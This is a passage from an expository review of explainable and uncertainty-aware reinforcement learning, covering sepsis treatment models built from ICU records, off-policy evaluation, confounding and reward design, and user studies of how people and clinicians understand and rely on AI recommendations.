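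## Studies on hospital records, where the true model is unknown

In a simulator, researchers can let the agent act on its recommendations and count the outcomes. Doing the same with critically ill patients would usually be unethical, so researchers use offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from records of treatments that clinicians chose. They then use similar records to estimate how well the learned policy would have done, which is called off-policy evaluation.

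The best-known example is the treatment of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Clinicians must repeatedly choose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced an agent that recommends doses of both.

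### From patient records to an MDP

The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, an open database from Boston. The system divides each stay into four-hour blocks and assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 states, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) used nearly the same procedure to build a public benchmark with 716 states.

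They describe a patient by 47 features, such as vital signs, and cluster similar descriptions into states. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The probability that an action leads from one state to another is the fraction of its recorded uses in the first state that led to the second. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, judged by 90-day mortality, with no discounting, so a Q-value is an estimated probability of survival.

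About 17,000 patients with 13 blocks each provide roughly 220,000 transitions, but there are 17,900 state-action pairs, so the average pair has only 12 or 13 examples. Many pairs have none, because clinicians have little reason, for example, to give a stable patient the highest vasopressor dose. Komorowski and colleagues had used a threshold of 5 occurrences, but Choudhary and colleagues estimate probabilities only for pairs that occur about 20 times or more. For the remaining pairs, the benchmark uses the average probabilities of the well-recorded actions in the same state.

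This is convenient for testing algorithms but would make some explanations false. If a doctor asked why the agent did not recommend a rarely used dose, the survival probability the model gave for that dose would actually describe a mixture of other doses.

The substitution also explains why choosing doses at random gives 78% survival in the benchmark, the same as the clinicians' estimated policy. The optimal policy reaches 88%, though part of that gain may come from picking actions that, by chance, look better in the records than they are. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to guide medical practice.

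One can still check what a policy does. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, trained a policy that achieves the highest possible survival probability in this benchmark, then removed its input features one at a time to see how its behaviour changed. The policy relied mostly on previous doses rather than the patient's changing condition. This warning is useful even if the transition probabilities are wrong, because it concerns the policy. Gross's survival probabilities, however, are exact only for the estimated MDP.

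Checking what would happen to patients under a policy is much harder. If the policy agrees with clinicians on half of all doses, independently at each step, only about 2 in 17,000 patients would have received the whole recommended course over 13 steps. Off-policy evaluation therefore has to weight a few patients very heavily or use a model to combine pieces of many patients' records.

### Two uncertainty figures for each recommended dose

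*Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) proposed showing clinicians how uncertain a recommendation is and why. Its agent, adapted from a method by Clements and colleagues, predicts the distribution of the return as well as its average. It represents the distribution by $N$ quantiles, where the return falls below the $i$-th quantile with probability $i/(N+1)$.

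A neural network with parameters $\theta$ predicts each quantile, $y_i(\theta,x,a)$, for action $a$ in state $x$. The data $\mathcal{S}$ don't determine $\theta$ exactly, so the method considers a distribution of plausible parameters. It then calculates

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}_{\theta\mid\mathcal{S}}\,(y_i(\theta,x,a))\big]$$

$$\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \operatorname{Var}_i\big[\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid\mathcal{S}}\,(y_i(\theta,x,a))\big]$$

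The first formula measures how much plausible networks disagree about each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. The second averages the networks first, then measures how far apart the quantiles are.

For example, suppose survival has a return of 10 and death a return of 0, and two equally plausible networks give survival probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. With ten quantiles, the first network predicts one 0 and nine 10s, and the second predicts three 0s and seven 10s. Their predictions differ at two quantiles, each with a variance of 25, so the epistemic variance is 50/10 = 5. The averaged quantiles are one 0, two 5s and seven 10s, which gives an aleatoric variance of 11. The two variances add up to 16, the total variance for an 80% chance of survival.

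The two parts always add up to the total, but the division depends on comparing quantiles. The networks' expected returns, 9 and 7, have a variance of only 1, so a method that compared expected returns would classify 1 of the 16 as epistemic and 15 as aleatoric. Since the agent chooses doses by expected return, the epistemic figure of 1 may be more relevant to whether the recommendation is right.

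Festor and colleagues checked the method in two small simulated grids. The first had 49 squares and no randomness. They kept only 1% of the agent's experiences of leaving the central square, and the method correctly gave that square high epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty was small everywhere.

In the second grid, which had 12 squares, the agent had to walk past a cliff while wind pushed it towards the edge 20% of the time. Aleatoric uncertainty was higher far from the goal, where the wind had more chances to push the agent over. Epistemic uncertainty was higher in squares at the far end, which the agent had reached less often because it kept falling. Both types of uncertainty were higher where one would expect, but the evidence is a coloured map of each grid. The true variance can be computed in grids this small, so one could also have checked the size of the estimates against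 it.

They then applied the method to a sepsis model adapted from the AI Clinician, with 752 states and 25 actions. Epistemic uncertainty fell as the number of visits to a state rose, and high values appeared only in less visited states. A measure of missing experience should behave this way, though the result doesn't rule out low values in some rare states. The comparison also uses visits to states, whereas a recommendation is for a particular dose, which hardly anyone may have received even in a common state.

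It is also unclear whose visits these were, because the paper's text refers to visits in the patient data, but the figure caption refers to simulated runs of the learned policy. The difference matters because an agent can visit a state thousands of times in an estimated MDP even if only a few real patients were in it. The agent's uncertainty could then become very small without any new evidence about patients.

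The proposed display would show the recommended dose with a confidence score based on epistemic uncertainty and an estimate of the variability of the patient's outcome based on aleatoric uncertainty. Clinicians would give little weight to a recommendation with a low confidence score and would watch the patient closely when outcome variability is high. Festor and colleagues also suggest that clinicians could concentrate on the patients with the highest uncertainty and leave those with high confidence to the AI.

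That last suggestion needs much stronger evidence than they provide. The display was a sketch, and they did not test it with clinicians or patients. They also did not test whether high-confidence recommendations were right more often, which would be difficult with these records because nobody knows the right doses.

### Showing which records an estimate depends on

Another way to explain an estimate is to show the evidence behind it. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) look for individual recorded steps that have a large effect on a policy's estimated value, so an expert can judge whether those records are believable.

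They mainly use fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates the value of a fixed policy by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation to recorded transitions. In their version, the estimate for a patient and a dose is the average over similar patients who received the same dose. The influence of transition $j$ is the change in the policy's estimated value $\hat{v}$ when one deletes that transition:

$$I_j = \hat{v}_{-j} - \hat{v}$$

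Suppose an estimate averages five similar cases, four with a value of −2 and one with −7, which gives −3. Deleting the unusual case raises the average to −2, a change of 33%. In general, deleting one of $n$ cases changes the average by the difference between the average and that case, divided by $n-1$. The deletion also changes the estimates for earlier states from which the policy leads to the affected state. Gottesman and colleagues derived formulas that add up both effects, so the program doesn't have to repeat the whole evaluation for every deletion.

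If no transition changes the estimate by more than a threshold, set at 5%, the estimate is at least stable. If some do, an expert reviews them. If an influential transition leads to a situation where no similar patient received the policy's next dose, the program can report without expert review that the data are insufficient.

Gottesman and colleagues first tried this in a cancer simulator, where they could calculate the true value of a policy that gives chemotherapy for 15 months and then stops.

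| Data | Error in the estimated value | Transitions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Enough similar cases | Under 1% | None |
| Too few cases | 38% | A sequence with no similar case to continue it |
| Some randomness in responses | 8% | Typical responses to treatment |
| Extreme outliers | 23% | Highly unusual responses |

The expert is useful for telling the last two situations apart, which the flags alone could not have done. However, these are single examples and do not show how often the method would catch a bad estimate.

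The hospital test used MIMIC-III records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy recommends the most common treatment among the 50 most similar situations recorded in one set of 346 stays. The evaluation used another 346 stays, with 6,863 transitions. The method flagged six transitions, and the paper discusses two that an intensive-care doctor on the team reviewed.

In one case, a patient's blood pressure appeared to drop sharply, but nobody treated the patient. Deleting this transition would have changed the policy's estimated value by 29%. The patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after, so the doctor concluded that the reading was probably a measurement error or a brief, harmless drop. In the other case, a patient deteriorated but treatment seemed to begin one step late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong timestamp. After the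 researchers corrected each record, the transition was no longer influential.

An explanation of this kind comes closer to what the Waterloo students wanted when they asked for the sample size. It can show that a survival estimate or a value depends heavily on one doubtful reading, though it doesn't describe what will happen to the patient. Relying on the expert's judgement is also risky, because a surprising record may be correct, and "correcting" it would make the data agree with what the expert already believed.

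Deleting one transition at a time also cannot reveal an error that all the records share. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) describes one that Shengpu Tang and colleagues found in 80% of the papers they examined on reinforcement learning for sepsis. These papers paired a summary of the patient's condition at the end of a time block with treatment given during that block. If a vasopressor had already raised the patient's blood pressure, the agent would treat the higher pressure as the condition in which the doctor chose the drug. An explanation could then present the higher pressure as a reason for giving the drug, when it was an effect of the drug.

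In simulations based on clinical data, policies trained with this error did not change mortality, but correcting it by shifting the treatments one step reduced mortality by 8–10%. Testing does not reveal the error if the test records contain it too. The fixed time blocks can cause another problem that retrospective tests do not detect. According to *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, agents trained on a regular schedule adapt poorly when decisions come at irregular times.

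### What more records cannot settle

Grouping different patients into one state can reverse the apparent effect of a treatment. Suppose a state contains 100 mildly ill and 100 severely ill patients. A high dose would raise survival from 90% to 95% in the first group and from 50% to 55% in the second. Doctors can tell who is severely ill, and they give the high dose to 10 mildly ill and 90 severely ill patients. On average, 59% of those on the high dose survive, compared with 86% on the low dose.

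An agent given only the combined state would recommend the low dose, although the high dose is better for everyone. Its confidence would also be high, because the 95% intervals for the two frequencies don't overlap. If the records include severity, a finer grouping could correct the recommendation, but each state would have fewer patients. If they don't, severity is a hidden confounder and more records would not help, as with glucose in Oberst and Sontag's simulated sepsis task.

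Comparing a policy with medical knowledge can sometimes expose the problem. High lactate is a danger sign, but Ren and Liao found that an agent called MedDT lowers the vasopressor dose as lactate rises, contrary to resuscitation guidelines. This may be because the records include dying patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment.

Choudhary and colleagues repeated the clustering with 30 random starting points and found no significant differences in the properties of the resulting MDPs. This is reassuring for a benchmark, but two models with the same average survival can still place the same patient in different groups, with different recommendations and explanations.

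Researchers also have to choose the reward. In the blood-pressure study, it depended on the next pressure reading, rising from −1 at 40 mmHg to 0 at 65 mmHg, with an exception for patients producing enough urine. Saying that a treatment has the highest value would then be a statement about blood pressure, not survival. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) instead uses inverse reinforcement learning to build a reward from factors linked to mortality and indicators in treatment guidelines. Researchers still have to make a choice, however, because many reward functions can fit the same clinicians' behaviour.

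Even a reward based on a real outcome can produce misleading results. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using records of 44,894 Korean patients. The reward was based mainly on disability after three months. A learned policy seemed to outperform doctors by 0.0069, or by 0.0101 when the reward also penalised early deterioration. The second result looked convincing because it had a p-value of 0.0002 and passed a standard check of how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain it away.

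Rhee then subtracted from each patient's outcome the outcome predicted from their condition on admission, and adjusted the deterioration penalty similarly. The advantage fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even the larger figure was only about 6% of the smallest difference that matters clinically.

Rhee interprets the drop to mean that the original reward mostly reflected how ill patients already were. This cannot be the whole explanation, because both policies start with the same patients, so subtracting an admission-based prediction should not change the difference between their true values. The drop suggests that the value estimates were inaccurate or that the states lacked relevant information from admission. The adjusted reward also omitted an extra penalty for death, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Rhee describes the adjustment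 as a stress test and estimates that it could remove up to 27% of a real benefit. The result still shows that an apparent improvement can easily depend on the reward's design.

### Recent systems and prospective tests

Some recent work adds uncertainty estimates to learned treatment recommendations, but tests them on hospital records. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) estimates the full distribution of returns for four sepsis policies, including ones that always give high or low doses. Part of its evidence is that the resulting treatment choices resemble those of an existing learned policy, which may itself be wrong.

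*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) combines an ensemble, meant to make recommendations more cautious, with a language model that writes a justification for each one. The justifications draw on the clinical context and retrieved expert knowledge, so they could be medically sensible without matching the agent's reasons. The system also generates synthetic patient histories to supplement the data on rare treatments. If it counted these histories as evidence, its uncertainty about a rare treatment would fall even though no more patients had received it.

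The evaluation of VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, shows the limits of even a large retrospective study. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) discusses this evaluation, which used records from Seoul and the Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in the Seoul group and 3.1 more in the Mayo Clinic group. But doctors had not treated anyone according to VentPilot's advice, and patients who are easier to treat may be more likely to receive the settings it recommends.

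Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is a protocol for a prospective study of new patients in four British intensive care units. The study aims to confirm that the software works reliably in real time. It also records the doses doctors choose and assessments by human evaluators. Such data could provide a limited check on explanations. Researchers could compare predicted with actual survival among patients whose doctors independently chose the recommended dose. This would test the predictions for that dose in those patients, but not predictions of how other patients would have fared on it.

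Finding out whether a recommendation helps requires assigning treatment strategies at random. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports a trial that did this with 3,959 patients, testing a simple rule for when to add the drug vasopressin in septic shock. Starting it earlier made little difference to 28-day mortality, which was 31.8% compared with 33.0%. The rule did not come from a learned policy. A similar trial of the AI Clinician could show whether its advice reduces deaths overall, but it would leave most of the individual probabilities behind the policy's explanations untested, because the policy has 25 possible doses in each of 750 states.

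## Studies with people: what they understand, ask for and act on

Khan and colleagues showed 37 computer science students five course recommendations each. The program had generated the explanations for three of the recommendations, and human advisers had written those for the other two. The students gave 111 responses to the program's explanations. In 65 of these (59%), the student could understand the explanation without further information, and in 84 (76%), the student believed it was accurate.

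The explanations gave frequencies such as 0.86 without stating that these were estimates. The students had no way to check them, so the 76% shows how often an explanation seemed plausible. To judge its accuracy, they would have needed the sample size, to gauge the random error, and the method of calculating the transition probabilities, which can reveal systematic errors such as treating students with different backgrounds as alike. Some students asked for this information. Khan and colleagues' 2011 summary of the study mentions the requests for the sample size but not those about the transition probabilities.

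Students more often doubted that the program's reward function matched their own goals. In 77 responses (69%), they wanted additional information, and many said the model should take account of their interests, career plans and preferred level of difficulty.

Students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 of the 111 responses, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of those. Khan and colleagues reasonably treat this as a sign that the explanations influenced students, but it doesn't show that the nine changes were improvements. In the earlier example, where the program's 85% should have been 65%, a student who objected to the recommended pair would be right, yet the explanation would be just as persuasive as if the figure were correct. To find out whether explanations help, a study would have to count separately the mistaken and the sound objections that students drop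 after reading them.

The university's advisers also saw the explanations and considered the transition probabilities useful for correcting their own impressions of which courses are hard. Any error in the program's figures could spread this way, because an adviser who has adopted the figures no longer checks them independently. Many students relied on that independent check. Of the 37 students, 21 found the program's and the adviser's explanations together most convincing, 12 preferred the adviser's alone and four preferred the program's alone.

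### Liking an explanation and understanding the agent

People's preferences between explanations are the easiest thing to measure. Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of sample explanations for the agent that crosses a grid with traps and a monster, and asked which helped them more to understand its behaviour. People tended to prefer explanations that covered the whole strategy and gave ample information. The researchers suggest that explanations of a single move may have seemed trivial because the best move was usually obvious. The survey didn't test whether anyone understood the agent better, and the explanations didn't show how uncertain the expected consequences were.

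Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, compared justifying a robot's move by its Q-value with justifying it by an estimated probability of success. They recruited 228 people online and analysed the answers of 183, after excluding those who had finished too quickly. The 84 who said they had little expertise in machine learning rated the usefulness of the probabilities at 7.56 out of 10 on average, and that of the Q-values at 1.94. The 22 self-described experts gave average ratings of 8.36 for the probabilities and 7.33 for the Q-values.

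The robot stated its probabilities as exact percentages, such as an 89.7% chance of reaching a table. Some of them came from a formula that converts a Q-value directly:

$$\hat{P} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R^T} + 1$$

Here $R^T$ is the total reward for finishing the task. If that reward is 1, the formula turns the Q-value of 0.621 in the table example into 89.7%. The two groups may therefore have seen the same information in different units. The percentage may also differ from the frequency a reader would take it to be. For the course adviser, with a Q-value of 7.65 and a reward of 10, the formula would give 94%, but the program's own estimate is 85%. Getting the percentages right is more important because people clearly prefer them.

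A stricter test is whether people can predict what the agent will do next. Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people equally among four conditions and showed them clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. One group saw only the clips. A second also received explanations in the form "action A is likely to increase variable P", adapted from one of Khan's templates. The other two received causal explanations, one group a basic version and the other a more detailed one. Each participant then made eight predictions, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

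| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal, basic | 10.90 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 |
| Template | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The basic causal explanations did significantly better than both the template and no explanation. The template did not do significantly better than no explanation, and someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. This was not a full test of Khan's method, because the template's sentences included no frequencies and no proof that the action was best.

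Participants' ratings of the explanations only partly matched these scores. They rated the basic causal explanations as significantly more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the template. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they said they understood, even though one predicted the agent better. The causal explanations also did not significantly increase trust. None of the explanations mentioned that regression had estimated the equations behind them.

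*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 81 people that measured both their predictions and their opinions. The paper's method trains additional networks to estimate how strongly each source of reward affects the agent in each state. A typical explanation is that one route passes close to dangerous blue obstacles and the other feels safer. Participants guessed which of two routes an agent would take, and the researchers arranged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong. Participants then saw an explanation and predicted the agent's choice in two more rounds.

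| Explanation | Both predictions right | Participants who found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 86% | 81% |
| Average Q-value of each route | 67% | 48% |
| Map of the agent's values | 63% | 32% |
| None | 55% | not applicable |

With about 20 people in each group, only the difference between the experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. The experiential explanations also had the highest average ratings on every question except the one about trust.

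They did not disclose that the additional networks could be wrong about the agent. The researchers combined the networks' outputs to predict the agent's action and were right 72% of the time, or 76% with a trained classifier. Accuracy rose above 90% in states where the estimated influence was strongest. A user who asks about a less critical decision could therefore receive an unfaithful explanation that is worded just as confidently.

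Predicting an agent's behavior perfectly would not reveal an error in its model, because an agent can be just as predictable when its estimates are wrong. To expose such errors, a study has to test people on the task itself.

Sreedharan and colleagues used a version of Sokoban in which players must turn on a switch before they can push a box. Whenever a player broke this hidden rule, the game restarted and displayed an explanation. One group of 23 read which condition was missing. Another group of 25 saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the screen an AI agent would focus on. The first group finished in 44 seconds on average, and the second in 134. However, the researchers had built the rule into the game, so they knew the explanation was true. If the agent had learned the rule wrongly, an equally clear explanation would presumably have slowed players down.

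In a separate comparison, 40 participants chose between an explanation that named the relevant rule and a shorter one that only pointed out the failed action or listed the costs. The longer explanation was preferred by 19 of 20 participants for failed actions and by 16 of 20 for costs. The program also calculated a confidence level for each explanation, but the study did not test whether showing it would help.

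In the coffee-making study, Singh and colleagues randomly assigned 37 people to see generated images and 33 to receive no explanation. The images helped people find what had gone wrong. The researchers planned to measure satisfaction, trust and mental effort separately, so that they would not mistake a popular explanation for an effective one.

### Robots that report their own confidence

Research on machine self-confidence comes closer to disclosing uncertainty. An autonomous system assesses how well it is likely to perform a task and reports the result to its operator. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested such reports with 155 people online. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid and could steer it, let it drive itself or abandon the mission. Craters ended the mission, and debris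 could push the robot off course when it was driving itself.

Before a mission, the robot simulated its route 100 times and converted the results into one of five confidence levels, from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants received these reports, while others received levels chosen at random. Everyone also completed missions without a report.

Missions failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. But participants also abandoned more missions when they had a report, so some of the avoided failures were abandoned missions rather than successes. Participants' stated trust in the robot did not rise significantly. Their behaviour changed more clearly, as they took over more of the driving when the reported confidence was low. They tended to do this whether or not the report was accurate, which Conlon and colleagues say shows how important accurate self-assessment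 is.

The robot ran its simulations in an exact model of the grid, so its reports reflected how hard the mission was and how much chance was involved, but not whether the model might be wrong. If a robot had learned a model that left out a crater, all 100 simulated runs could succeed and the report would be "very good". Participants who received random reports tended to follow them, which suggests that people would follow this report too.

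Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe the framework behind these reports. It has five parts: the expected outcome, the quality of the planning method, the validity of the model and data, the match with the user's intentions, and past performance. They worked out how to calculate the first two, assuming the model is correct, and left the other three to future work. They note that a favourable expected outcome is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it.

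Israelsen and colleagues propose checking a model's validity by testing how well its transition probabilities fit the system's recorded experience. Suppose the course adviser estimates a frequency of 0.85, but only 13 of the next 20 students finish, as expected if the true frequency were 0.65. At 0.85, 13 or fewer would finish only about 2% of the time, so the program could warn that its model may be wrong. The test needs new records, because the original 17 of 20 fit the 0.85 estimate perfectly. A robot on its first job in a new road network has no records at all. Israelsen and colleagues consider the design of such tests for large neural models an open problem.

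### Doctors who receive right and wrong advice

Some of the best evidence on reliance comes from intensive care, because researchers can compare a doctor's prescriptions with and without AI advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed doses of two drugs for 16 patients. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no additional information, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with an explanation.

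The AI suggestions significantly influenced the doses, but adding an explanation did not increase their influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how much the explanations affected their prescriptions, so asking doctors whether they use an explanation is a poor way to find out. The explanations showed how important each patient feature was to the suggestion, but not how many similar patients the suggestion was based on. A different kind of explanation might have had more effect.

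More influence is desirable only if the advice is good. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) therefore included unsafe recommendations in a physical simulation of an intensive care unit. Doctors prescribed doses for simulated patients, saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise their prescriptions. They revised them in 105 of 228 trials (46%), which includes both helpful and harmful changes. The study found no statistically significant relationship between how unusual a doctor's initial dose was and how well the doctor stopped unsafe advice.

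The initial doses varied widely even when doctors had identical information, which makes it hard to define a correct dose. Researchers can more easily agree that some doses are dangerous. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), which used six simulated sepsis patients, doctors in a pilot test agreed with 93% of the researchers' ratings of recommendations as safe or unsafe. Such studies can show whether doctors catch obvious mistakes, but they are less informative about subtle errors in an estimated survival probability, where the experts who set the standard may be unsure.

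The strongest evidence on imperfect advice comes from Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 2026). They evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions each, with one of three types of advice.

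Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Even if they accepted every optimal recommendation, they must have found the optimal treatment in at least 36% of the cases where the advice was not optimal. This is much more encouraging than the robot study, perhaps because these physicians had the expertise to judge the advice. Students choosing courses they have never taken may be more like the robot's operators.

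The comparison with always following the advice doesn't show how well the physicians would have done without AI. The experiment also varied how much reasoning the advice left to the physician, but not how much data the advice was based on. Physicians might have overruled the system more selectively if they had known it performed worse in complex cases.

### How much uncertainty to show

An explanation that reports its uncertainty is longer and harder to read, and people may ignore or misunderstand the additional information. Results from several of these studies support keeping explanations short. In the sepsis experiment, physicians given a less prescriptive type of advice chose the optimal treatment 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those given simple recommendations. The more detailed causal explanations of StarCraft II did not improve predictions. Few people found the map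 of the agent's values useful, although it contained far more information than a sentence about blue obstacles.

Van der Waa's participants wanted ample information, and most of Sreedharan's preferred the longer explanation. Many of the Waterloo students also wanted more than they received. Cruz's non-experts were comfortable with percentages, so numbers don't necessarily put people off. But most of this evidence is about preferences, and people might prefer an explanation with an interval without making better decisions.

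Further information probably helps more when the reader considers the decision open. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) studied how critical care clinicians used different kinds of AI information. The clinicians experienced friction when the AI intervened in straightforward decisions, such as whether to treat low blood pressure at all. Seeing what other doctors had done led many to reconsider their first choice. Once they were open to alternatives, estimates of how the risk differed between treatments helped them compare the options. An interval around those estimates would be most relevant at that point.

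A one-word confidence level is the shortest way to express uncertainty, but the robot study shows that people may follow it even when it is meaningless. A count such as "17 of 20 students finished" is almost as short, but none of the experiments described here compared explanations that included the amount of data behind them with explanations that left it out. It is therefore unknown whether the Waterloo students would have made better choices with the sample size they asked for.

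The course adviser would be a suitable test case. Some participants would read "85% finish" and others "17 of 20 finished", and in each group the estimate would be roughly right for half the recommendations and badly wrong for the rest. Before showing the advice, researchers should also ask participants how sure they are of their own choice, because *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) raises the possibility that people with misplaced confidence in themselves also rely on AI at the wrong times.

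Getting people to follow the advice less would not be enough to make such an experiment a success. If every frequency was equally likely beforehand, 17 successes in 20 leave about an 81% chance that the recommended pair is better than one with a known frequency of 0.75, so a student with no other information should usually take the advice. The count helps a student who knows something else, such as that the course has a new and much stricter lecturer, because it shows how little evidence this knowledge has to outweigh.
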